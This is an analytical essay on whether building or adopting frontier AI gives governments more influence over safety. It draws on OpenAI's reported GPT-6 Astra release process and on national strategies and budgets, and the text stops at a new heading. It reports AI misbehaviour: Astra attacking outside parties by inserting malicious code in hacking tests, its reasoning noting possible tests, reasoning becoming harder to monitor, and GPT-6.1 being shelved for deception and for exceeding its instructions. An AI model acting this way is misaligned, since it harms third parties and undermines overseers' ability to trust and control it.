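# Building frontier AI or adopting it: which national strategy gives a government more influence over safety

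## The two strategies and what influence over safety means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term "general-purpose" comes from the EU's AI Act of 2024, which uses it for models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, as opposed to software for a single job such as reading X-rays. Only a few companies, called frontier developers, train models at this level, and most of the models come from the United States and China. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known American developers.

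Where the frontier begins is partly a matter of convention. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) borrowed its threshold from a Californian law, Senate Bill 53, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both fall below that threshold, according to estimates from July 2026, although both train and release general-purpose models. A fixed threshold will become less useful as processing power (compute) gets cheaper, because models well behind the best will cross it.

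Governments that want a share in AI can put their money and political effort into building frontier models or into adopting AI. A frontier-building strategy aims to have frontier models developed at home. Its supporters hope for revenue, military and economic independence, and a supply of advanced AI that no foreign government can cut off. An adoption-led strategy aims to spread the use of AI across the economy and public services, whoever built it. The money goes to things such as skills, data centres for running models, and versions that work in the local language. A country can do some of both, and the label depends on where it puts most of its effort.

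People defend both strategies on many grounds, but this section considers only how much real influence each gives a government over how companies build, test and release the most capable systems. The case for building is that a host government, meaning one whose law covers a frontier developer's headquarters, can reach the people who make the decisions. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) grants that policy made where AI is developed has "outsized leverage over the entire world", and adds that everyone else's access to chips and models depends on the trade and foreign policies of the great powers. The case for adopting is that a government can use its country's market to influence developers based elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues use "middle power" for a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulation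 gives it some say over how companies deploy models and what they must demonstrate. They acknowledge that such a country has to govern models from companies "it cannot license or tax".

Neither case can be judged without knowing which decisions there are to influence.

### One model from training to use

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and published a detailed account of the weeks before. No other detailed account exists, and OpenAI has an interest in looking careful, but its account lays out the sequence of decisions.

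Models like Astra learn from very large datasets and then go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and receive rewards for good results. During the summer, AI agents in an OpenAI hacking test compromised another organisation's systems, in what the company calls the Hugging Face incident. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it isolated its research systems better and extended its monitoring. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much compute as the activity it covers. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the pause may be the first public case of a frontier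 developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

Internal testing of Astra overlapped with its training. OpenAI measures its models against its own Preparedness Framework, a policy that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the corresponding safeguards. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploit-writing, but it might have seen the same flaws in its training data, so OpenAI assembled a new set of flaws that had become public only between June and August. On that set, Astra scored 39% and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. In another trial, Astra worked on a widely used browser for 29 hours and broke out of it. Experts then noticed that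 this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official release. In *Path to Astra*, posted on September 1, 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first time it had put a model at that level.

OpenAI's staff used Astra before any customer did. The company let employees use it widely as a coding agent only after it had passed an alignment evaluation (a check that the model behaves as its makers intend) and gone through a period of restricted use.

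Outside evaluators also tested Astra before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the launch, covers work by a British government institute and three private organisations, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. Apollo had only three days to test a near-final version. It found little misbehaviour, but at the highest effort setting Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in about half the samples. Apollo therefore did not treat the good results as substantial evidence either way.

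An internal report on the safeguards then went to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. OpenAI also set the terms of release. A limited set of organisations got Astra on the first day, and paying customers got it over the following days. OpenAI charged programmers $10 per million input tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) and $50 per million output tokens. By default the model refuses to write working exploits, even as a demonstration, but vetted security professionals can apply for looser limits through a programme called Daybreak.

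OpenAI kept some control over the model after releasing it. Automated monitors check the model's reasoning and actions while it works for customers and can halt a task. The company can also restrict or ban an account.

### Build, evaluate, deploy

Each of these decisions is a point at which a government could, in principle, intervene. They fall into three groups.

| Group | What the developer decides | What a government could try |
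|---|---|---|
| Build | Whether to start, pause or enlarge a training run; how to secure it; when staff may use the model | License or limit large runs; set security standards; control the supply of chips or compute |
| Evaluate | Which dangers to test for; who tests, for how long and with what access; which result would block a release | Require tests; run its own; set a pass mark; demand the results |
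| Deploy | Whether to release, to whom, where and with which safeguards; when to withdraw | Delay or forbid a release; attach conditions; order a withdrawal; refuse to buy |

Internal use belongs with building because it happens inside the developer's company. A rule that takes effect when a product reaches the market comes too late for a model that has already spent weeks writing code there. Evaluation happens at every stage, but governments mostly care about pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before release. Deployment is a continuing decision only while the developer runs the model on computers it controls. If the developer publishes the trained parameters, making the model open-weight, anyone can copy and alter it, and an order to withdraw it will achieve very little.

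Three public bodies appear repeatedly at these points. Two are safety institutes, meaning government bodies that test advanced models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested Astra, examines models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models under agreements with their developers. The third body, the European AI Office, is a regulator within the European Commission that supervises the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

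### The counterfactual test

Influence over safety is the ability to change a developer's decision about training, testing or releasing a frontier model. A natural test is to compare the decision a developer made after a government acted with the decision the developer would have made if the government had done nothing. If the two are the same, the government had no influence over that decision.

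Nobody observes the second decision, so an outsider can only look for indirect evidence, such as a plan that predates the government's move, a complaint from the company, or a different choice by the same company in a country whose government stayed silent. Companies' own explanations are less reliable, since a company may prefer to call a concession voluntary or to blame a government for a delay it wanted anyway. In June 2026, for example, the US government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The company described the arrangement as voluntary (Fortune, 2026), but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model" (quoted in Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). The memo is better evidence because it suggests the company did something it would not have chosen.

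Visible compliance can also understate or overstate a government's leverage. A developer that expects an order may comply before the government issues it, which leaves no visible sign of the government's leverage. A government may also demand something a company was already going to do. If a ministry had called for a pause in OpenAI's training in early August, it could have taken credit for the real pause a few days later, even though its demand had no effect.

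The test makes it easier to distinguish four things that people tend to confuse when discussing national AI strategy: having a rule, having access, changing a decision, and changing it towards safety.

Having a rule is the easiest sign of influence to verify, and perhaps for that reason the most overrated. Schwab and colleagues reviewed provisions in twenty middle-power jurisdictions, including the EU, in four areas: assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen had provisions in at least three areas. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU had a binding requirement for developers to evaluate their models. Even a binding rule changes nothing if it requires only what developers already do. A government can also have influence without a rule, as the request over GPT-5.6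 suggests.

Access means that a government's experts can examine the model, ideally before release. This can produce useful knowledge. AISI found that in simulated hacking exercises Astra would sometimes attack outside parties, for instance by slipping malicious code into an open-source project. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Whether such knowledge gives a government leverage depends on what OpenAI would have done without it, and the publication of the findings alongside the launch does not settle that. Schwab and colleagues report that almost every evaluation body among the middle powers lacks the power to act on what it finds.

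Finally, a government can change a decision without making it safer. Governments have other aims, such as trade, prestige or an advantage over a rival, and could well press a developer to release sooner or to refuse less. Even when a government restricts a model, the effect on safety can be hard to judge. In the same month as the GPT-5.6 request, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which limit the supply of technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw two of its best models. This clearly changed a decision, but limits on a model with strong hacking skills restrict defenders as well as attackers. OpenAI reports that under the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which security teams use to confirm that a flaw is real, compared with 92% under the looser Daybreak settings. Anyone who credits a government with improving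 safety therefore has to argue that the change made severe harm less likely on balance, not just that it was strict.

### Who decides when no government does

By default the developer decides whether to release a model, and sometimes it chooses caution. On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was scrapping the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company confirmed the decision the same day. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the decision to safety concerns that OpenAI's researchers raised during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company regarded as high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back for further directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet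 the Bar'*).

This was about as consequential a safety decision as a developer can make, and on the reported facts OpenAI made it itself, using its own staff's tests and its own standards. Fear of lawsuits or future regulation may have played some part, but Jain's explanation rests on how the model behaved. The episode is therefore evidence that a developer decided in favour of safety but, as far as outsiders can tell, not that any government, including the American one, had leverage over the decision.

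Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had used the same discretion to release GPT-6 Astra, knowing that the model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor than its predecessor's. It said so in the system card. Its leadership judged that better behaviour in other tests, together with the new safeguards, made up for this. OpenAI added that it would not accept further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways of showing that a model is aligned. The company will set that limit unless a government finds a way to do so. OpenAI can also rewrite the policy behind such judgments, and on August 18 it announced that it would do so to extend the Preparedness Framework's safeguards across training as well as deployment.

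## How to tell whether a national strategy builds or adopts

Few governments call their own strategy frontier-building or adoption-led. Most promise both, and a minister has every reason to make a modest programme sound like a bid for the frontier. To classify a strategy, a reader has to compare the stated ambition with the money, computers, targets and legal powers behind it. Five questions cover most of what matters:

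1. Where does the money go? Separate the money for training general-purpose models from the money for skills, data, public services and data centres that will mostly run other people's models. Keep private companies' pledges apart from public budgets.
2. How much compute does the government reserve for training, and how many users share it? A supercomputer that serves hundreds of research groups will not produce a frontier model, however fast it is.
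3. Does the text name a frontier-scale general-purpose model as a goal? Look for a size, a date or a comparison with the best existing models. The words "sovereign" and "homegrown" are not enough.
4. Which adoption targets does it set? A share of firms, a number of trained workers or a rank among other countries is a target. "Accelerating uptake" is not.
5. Which body is responsible for safety, and what can it do? Some bodies can demand a model or delay its release, while others can test only what a developer agrees to share.

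Whether a strategy counts as building or adopting depends on the answers about money, compute, goals and targets. If they conflict, compute deserves the most weight, because nobody can train a frontier model without it. Either kind of strategy can include a strong or a weak safety body, so the safety body does not affect the classification, although it is the part of a strategy that bears most directly on developers' decisions.

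### The American, British and European texts

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in the AGORA policy archive as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), begins by stating that America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world" and must also lead in applying them. Budgets are little help in classifying the plan, because private companies pay for training in the United States. The federal government contributes in other ways, such as faster permits for data centres, federal land to put them on, lighter regulation and tighter export controls on chips, all of which favour building. But the administration also describes slow adoption, especially in large organisations, as the bottleneck to realising AI's potential, and it wants agencies to give frontier language models to every employee whose work could benefit. On balance, this is a frontier-building strategy, because it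 names the frontier as a goal and the companies that can reach it already have their headquarters in the country.

The plan assigns CAISI to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks "in partnership with" their developers. It sets no standard that the systems must pass and gives CAISI no power to stop a release.

*America's AI Action Plan* is already an incomplete guide to what Washington does, although the White House's page for it presents it as the national roadmap and lists no successor. In the plan, the administration wrote that the choice between an open and a closed release was "fundamentally up to the developer". Less than a year later, in June 2026, it imposed export controls on Anthropic. The controls barred only foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, but Anthropic could not check nationality in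 real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan dates from January 2025. No single document appears to have replaced it, but the current plan is spread across several updates, some issued since Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. A progress report from the technology department, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), lists £2 billion to expand public compute twentyfold by 2030, up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit that invests in British companies, and £240 million for AISI. The adoption targets are more specific than anything in the plan about models. Ministers want Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country and to give 10 million workers AI skills by 2030. In June 2026 the UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* (2026) added more than £200 million for adoption, and in October HM Treasury's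 *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI and £60 million for the sovereign fund.

Britain's compute figures show why the number of users matters. Public AI capacity rose from 2 to 21 exaFLOPs between 2024 and 2025, according to an infographic that accompanies the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), and the target for 2030 is 420. An exaFLOP here is 10^18 operations per second, so 21 exaFLOPs yield about 1.8 × 10^24 operations a day. At full rated speed, a training run using all of this capacity would pass California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 55 days. Real runs fall well short of rated speed, so several months is more likely. Britain could therefore train a model above the threshold if it gave one developer all of its public capacity for that long.

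The government has chosen to divide the capacity instead. The UK Sovereign AI Fund offers a company up to a million GPU hours, each an hour's use of one AI chip. If each chip performs 10^15 operations per second, a million hours comes to 3.6 × 10^24 operations, less than 4% of the threshold. The fund's investments range from about £1 million to £10 million. The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?* reported that Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said of data centre projects that Britain "shouldn't try to outrun the US or China". Britain's strategy is mainly to adopt AI, with some support for smaller-scale building and a large safety institute.

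AISI has more than a hundred technical staff. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), compared it with the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect child workers, but they achieved little until the state had inspectors to enforce them. AISI is in roughly the opposite position, because it already has the inspectors, but Narayan's promise to "legislate wherever necessary" suggests that much of the law is still to come.

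The EU's two main texts complement each other. The European Commission (2025) launched the AI Continent Action Plan in April 2025 to make Europe a global leader in AI, and describes the Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 as the next step. The *Apply AI Strategy* (European Commission, 2025) puts around €1 billion into AI for sectors such as healthcare, robotics and manufacturing. Only 13.5% of EU businesses were using AI, and the Commission wants companies to follow an "AI first" policy of considering AI whenever they have a problem to solve.

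The Commission also wants "excellence in frontier AI". The Decoder's *European Commission launches Apply AI and AI in Science strategies* reports that a Frontier AI Initiative will run competitions for open frontier models, and that about €600 million will pay for researchers and start-ups to use large-scale compute. The Commission plans to double AI spending under Horizon Europe, its research programme, to more than €3 billion a year, but that money covers many kinds of AI research. Overall, the strategy is adoption-led, although its frontier goal is more explicit than Britain's. The EU's legal powers over developers come from the AI Act, a separate law that would apply whichever strategy the Commission chose.

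### Other countries compared

For the remaining countries, the most useful comparison is Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), updated in March. Any strategy a government has published since then would supersede the paper's descriptions.

South Korea comes closest of the middle powers to a building strategy. In June 2025 it announced $75 billion for sovereign AI, and Chatham House reports that the country's lead strategist wants "full-stack" sovereignty, in which no critical part of an AI system depends on a foreign company or government. Japan buys compute and frontier models from American companies and invests in Japanese-language models for public services. India and Singapore emphasise better public services. The United Arab Emirates used its money and cheap electricity to become the first foreign host of Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme.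 Hosting can look like building because both need enormous data centres, but OpenAI still has its headquarters and makes its training decisions in the United States.

| Country or bloc | Text or description | Effort towards building | Effort towards adoption | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | "Most powerful" systems as a goal; help with permits, land and power | Frontier models for federal staff; exports of American AI | Frontier-building |
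| United Kingdom | Action Plan, January 2025, with updates to October 2026 | Fund of up to £500m, plus £60m; shared public compute | Fastest adopter in the G7; AI skills for 10 million workers by 2030 | Adoption-led |
| EU | AI Continent Action Plan, April 2025; Apply AI Strategy, October 2025 | Frontier model competitions; about €600m for access to compute | About €1bn for use in industry and public services | Adoption-led, with a frontier goal |
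| Japan | Chatham House, March 2026 | Japanese-language models | Partnerships to speed up adoption; productivity as the workforce shrinks | Adoption-led |
| South Korea | Chatham House, March 2026 | $75bn announced; "full-stack" sovereignty | Secondary in Chatham House's account | Building, but not yet at the frontier |
| India | Chatham House, March 2026 | Domestic capacity for the country's many languages | Healthcare, agriculture and welfare | Adoption-led |
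| Singapore | Chatham House, March 2026 | SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asian languages | AI across public services | Adoption-led |
| UAE | Chatham House, March 2026 | $200bn pledged for infrastructure; hosts a 1-gigawatt Stargate site | Access to advanced American models | Adoption-led, as a host of data centres |
| China | AI Plus plan, 2025; Chatham House, March 2026 | Seeks to dominate the frontier | Spread of everyday AI appears to be the policy priority | Frontier-building, with a strong adoption programme |

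### How classification goes wrong

The most common mistake is to treat an announcement as spending. In January 2026, DSIT listed £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. In a June document, the UK government was still promising to launch the tender "soon". The same document also gives £750 million as the price of a separate "new national AI supercomputer", so readers could mistake the two machines for one.

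It is also easy to count the same money twice. Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026) covered a June package for the chip industry. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* later described a £1.1 billion "AI sovereignty plan" that included £750 million for a supercomputer and domestic chips. Both articles probably refer to the same £1.1 billion. Private pledges inflate totals much further. DSIT attributes £28.2 billion of investment to Britain's five AI Growth Zones, which have easier planning and energy rules for data centres, but the targeted public funding is £5 million per zone.

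Headlines can also misstate what the money is for. In *Budget 2026*, Koopman (2026) reported more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms, but the headline mentioned only the firms. HM Treasury's announcement for the same Budget lists £415 million for biosecurity, AISI and cyber defence. Counting the full £700 million as money for building would therefore badly misrepresent the strategy.

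The label "sovereign" misleads in a different way, because it also covers projects that may be good investments but give a government no say over a frontier model. Britain's Sovereign AI Unit gave compute to the developers of MACE, a model that simulates materials. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI models serve local languages, and Switzerland built Apertus to be fully open to inspection. People now use even the word "frontier" loosely. The European Commission plans to support a "frontier AI model" adapted to manufacturing, which sounds more like a specialised industrial tool than a rival to GPT-6 Astra.

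Some strategies claim to do everything. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that the British government wants a country that "develops, deploys, and benefits from the most advanced AI". That aim is compatible with any budget, so a better guide is what the government does when its aims compete for the same chips or money. Britain has so far spread its chips widely.

A country's position can also change while its strategy stays the same. Ineffable, a British company that aims to build superintelligence, raised $1.1 billion in what the UK government calls the largest seed round in European history. If it reached the frontier and stayed in Britain, the UK would become a host government despite its adoption-led strategy. The reverse happened in 2014, when Google bought the London company DeepMind for more than $500 million. Chatham House now regards the sale as a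 major strategic loss for Britain.

### The case for adoption

The best-known theory behind adoption comes from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding argues that countries overtook others during past industrial revolutions by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as machine tools, electricity and computers, more widely across their economies, even when others led in the underlying science. These technologies take decades to spread but raise productivity in many industries. Ding argues that this produced larger gains than dominating a new industry and collecting the profits while the lead lasted, which is a common explanation for why some countries pulled ahead. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany excelled in chemistry, but the United States had a broader base of mechanical engineers and put machinery to use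 across its economy. Ding therefore recommends investing in widespread engineering skills rather than a few champions.

Countries that build frontier AI don't necessarily adopt it most widely. Microsoft estimated that around 60% of working-age people in the UAE and Singapore used generative AI in the second half of 2025, which put these countries first and second in the world. The United States came 24th, with less than 30%. Microsoft extrapolated from data on its own products, so the exact ranks are uncertain, but the gap is too large for that to explain it. In the Global AI Index of 2024, which Chatham House uses to compare countries' overall AI capacity, including research and investment, the United States is first, Singapore third and the UAE 20th. Singapore ranks near the top of both lists even though it has no frontier developer.

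*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) applies similar reasoning to middle powers, arguing that the race they can still win is to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies. In a summary published by the Foundation for American Innovation, Leicht and Ball warn against "waiting for a sovereign solution that never arrives". They say middle powers need to work out how to guarantee access to imported models, reform public institutions, occupy a valuable bottleneck in the AI economy, and support citizens as income shifts from labour to capital. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* makes the economic point more bluntly, calling frontier models a "low-margin, winner-takes-all" part of the industry and recommending less advanced domestic models combined with import deals with several suppliers.

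This is a good argument about prosperity, and probably the right one for most middle powers, but it is a much weaker argument about influence over safety. Ding's theory explains economic power, and a country could grow rich by using American models without having any say in how American companies train them. Leicht and Ball concede that middle powers do not control "whether and how AI gets built". Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* does connect adoption with safety, arguing that people will trust AI only if organisations deploy it safely, but this concerns how AI is used in places like hospitals and shipyards more than a developer's decision to release a model.

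### The sovereignty case for building

Opponents of relying on imports start from the risk of losing access. A developer can switch off a hosted model overnight, unlike a steam engine or a machine tool, which a country could keep once it had bought one. The recent suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that this risk is real. Weeks earlier, in May 2026, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Singapore, told parliament that the government had no direct access to Anthropic's Mythos model and could not count on early access to future ones, as ORF Middle East reports. Leicht accepts in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* that middle powers' safety from AI-powered threats depends on access to the best foreign defences.

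In an open letter, British tech executives called for £20 billion of investment in sovereign AI, warning that the country risked losing resilience and influence (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). The government's Council for Science and Technology feared that Britain would become a "high-value AI customer" (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*).

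An expensive programme can still leave a country dependent on foreign AI. Spending £20 billion, many times Britain's current fund, would not remove the need for the best American model if the domestic one were clearly worse. Ministers presented Britain's October package as a way to rely less on foreign technology, but its new AI Biosecurity Lab will use up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury.

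How much this matters depends on the frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best models and cheap or open-weight alternatives. In *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a workshop held in June 2026, Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance treats the size of this gap as a central uncertainty. If open-weight models stay competitive, a country can protect itself against a cut-off without reaching the frontier. If the frontier developers pull away, building becomes more valuable and harder to afford. In either case, being able to do without a foreign developer does not give a country leverage over safety, such as how that developer tests its models.

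### Four routes between building and importing

Chatham House recommends that middle powers choose among four routes. None requires a country to train a frontier model alone, but they lead to different relationships with the companies that train such models.

A country that specialises tries to become indispensable in one part of the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. This makes ASML a chokepoint, meaning a point in the supply chain with so few suppliers that one country can interrupt it. Chatham House calls the company a bargaining chip for the Netherlands. However, few countries have a company in this position, and it is hard to predict which specialisms will matter in the 2030s.

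A government that aligns commits to either US or Chinese technology in return for access, as the UAE has done. This is quick and avoids most of the cost of development. But the government may have to accept the larger power's standards and rules, so it could have less freedom to object to frontier models even though it has excellent access to them.

Governments can also pool money, regulation and purchasing power. The EU is the most developed example, and Chatham House expects it to gain collective leverage without ever leading at the frontier. EU members still depend heavily on American cloud companies.

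Japan and Singapore hedge by combining foreign suppliers with domestic capacity where independence matters most, and they try to keep the ability to switch. This requires skilled buyers and common technical standards, and it may irritate all the suppliers. Hedging protects a country well against dependence on any single company, but a country that spreads its purchases thinly may not be an important customer to any of them.

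Specialising and pooling look more promising for influence over safety than aligning or hedging, because they can give a government something that developers or their suppliers would find hard to replace. This leverage is still only potential, since the Netherlands could in principle attach safety conditions to ASML's exports, but Chatham House discusses the company in terms of trade and geopolitics. The Stanford memo adds that such leverage may work only once, because companies will look for other suppliers after the first threat.

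### Whether governments choose with safety in mind

Chatham House groups the motives in the strategies it reviewed under national security, economic growth, public services, geopolitical competition, national values and, for the United States and China alone, domination of the frontier. The list does not include influence over how developers train, test or release their models, though some of the motives are closely related. For example, Chatham House notes that leading powers use frontier AI to shape global norms and standards, and a government could equally use that position to promote safety or its own companies.

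British officials come closest to giving safety influence as a reason. DSIT credits AISI, which chairs an international network of testing bodies, with "amplifying the UK's influence on how advanced systems are evaluated and controlled", but it uses this to justify its spending on AISI, not the decision to adopt rather than build. The Council for Science and Technology also defines AI sovereignty in terms of having enough influence, according to EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026). That influence is meant to let Britain make its own strategic choices, which a country could do without any change in how OpenAI and Anthropic operate.

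The American plan has a section on evaluating frontier models for national security reasons. The argument is that American developers are ahead, so the dangers of their models show what adversaries will soon have. This is a sensible reason to test a model, but testing would serve that purpose by revealing a danger, even if the developer changed nothing.

The Stanford memo helps to explain the pattern. In many middle powers and emerging economies, debates about sovereignty focus on dependence, market concentration and subordination to the great powers, while cyberattacks, biological threats and rogue AI agents seem remote. When the US government blocked access to Fable, people abroad reacted mainly with alarm at an American "kill switch", although the episode also drew attention to the model's dangerous capabilities. The memo suggests that these priorities could change if widely available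 models caused serious harm across borders, for instance by disrupting critical infrastructure.

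## What it takes to join the frontier builders

Few governments build frontier models for the sake of safety, but one that did would need the same chips, electricity, researchers, and data as any other builder, and enough revenue or investment to keep paying for them. Chips and money are currently the hardest to get.

### Chips and electricity

Analysts often measure AI compute in H100-equivalents, each the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The world has about 17.1 million, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). OpenAI alone could use about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, up from 400,000 a year earlier and 100,000 the year before that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated OpenAI's figures from the power capacity the company disclosed (*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026). Epoch thinks Anthropic had a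 million or more.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the United States at about 75% of global AI compute, China at 15% and the EU at 5%. The American and Chinese figures match data that Epoch AI published for May 2025, so they were already becoming dated. More recently, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives China about 11%, measured by power, and expects Europe to have only around 5% in 2031. The methods differ, so China's share may not have fallen, but in every estimate the rest of the world has very little.

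Ownership is even more concentrated than these shares suggest. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A newcomer also has few suppliers to choose from. Nvidia chips provide over 60% of all AI compute, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

Those chips need a great deal of electricity. OpenAI's data centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. The company's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. Europe 2031 projects about 21 gigawatts for all of Europe in 2031, so a single American company could have half as much four years sooner.

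### Researchers, data and investment

Finding researchers is less of an obstacle. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who moved to California years ago, so it shows who might return home for a good enough offer. Many would want access to chips that their home countries lack.

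Most of the data used to train frontier models is already public, according to the same blueprint, but cleaning it and having experts label it costs money. South Korea plans to spend 800 billion won (about $590 million) on training data for its next model project, a sixth of the state's contribution.

The gap is widest in investment. Private AI investment in the United States was nearly $286 billion in 2025, compared with $12.4 billion in China, although the Chinese figure excludes much state-directed funding. Brookings, which cites these numbers, says five American companies will probably spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure.

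### Three months of OpenAI's costs

OpenAI's accounts give a sense of what it costs to stay at the frontier. In the third quarter of 2026, the company had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to documents described in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Its adjusted costs were therefore $20.9 billion, or about $227 million a day.

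Two middle powers, Japan and South Korea, have model programmes large enough to compare. Japan has committed up to 1 trillion yen ($6.2 billion) over five years to a consortium led by SoftBank, including 387.3 billion yen in fiscal 2026 (Chen, 2026, *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*). South Korea plans to invest 4.7 trillion won in a frontier project starting next year (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). In South Korea's older programme, a competition between domestic developers, renting chips for the three remaining teams costs about 120 billion won for six months, an official said (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*).

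| Programme | Public money | How long it would cover OpenAI's adjusted costs |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, current competition | 120bn won ($89m) for six months of chips | About 9 hours |
| Japan, SoftBank-led consortium | 387.3bn yen ($2.4bn) in fiscal 2026 | About 11 days |
| South Korea, planned frontier project | 4.7tn won ($3.5bn) in the 2027 budget | About 15 days |

South Korea's president has also proposed spending 21.3 trillion won (about $16 billion) on AI, chips and data centres in 2027 (Stan, 2026, *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*), an amount OpenAI would spend in about ten weeks.

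The comparison is unfair in several ways, most of which make the national programmes look worse than they are. OpenAI's costs include running ChatGPT and selling to businesses, which a government doesn't have to do to train a model. The table also leaves out private money. South Korea will require companies to match its investment, which would double the total. The chips South Korea buys will last for years, whereas OpenAI mostly rents its chips. On the other side, OpenAI's adjusted figure excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). An operating loss also isn't the same as cash spent.

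Comparing spending on compute alone is fairer. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. South Korea has earmarked 3.9 trillion won ($2.9 billion) for chips, about 6% as much. If companies match that in full, the total would be perhaps 12% of OpenAI's figure.

A newcomer must then keep paying. Anthropic had costs of about $17.5 billion in the same quarter, but revenue from customers covered nearly all of them, leaving an operating loss of $567 million. OpenAI relies more on investors. The first $11 billion of its latest funding round, described in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), would cover its adjusted loss for about one quarter. A state programme starts with neither Anthropic's customers nor OpenAI's investors, so a finance ministry has to cover the shortfall every year until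 the programme finds customers or investors of its own.

### What national programmes have produced

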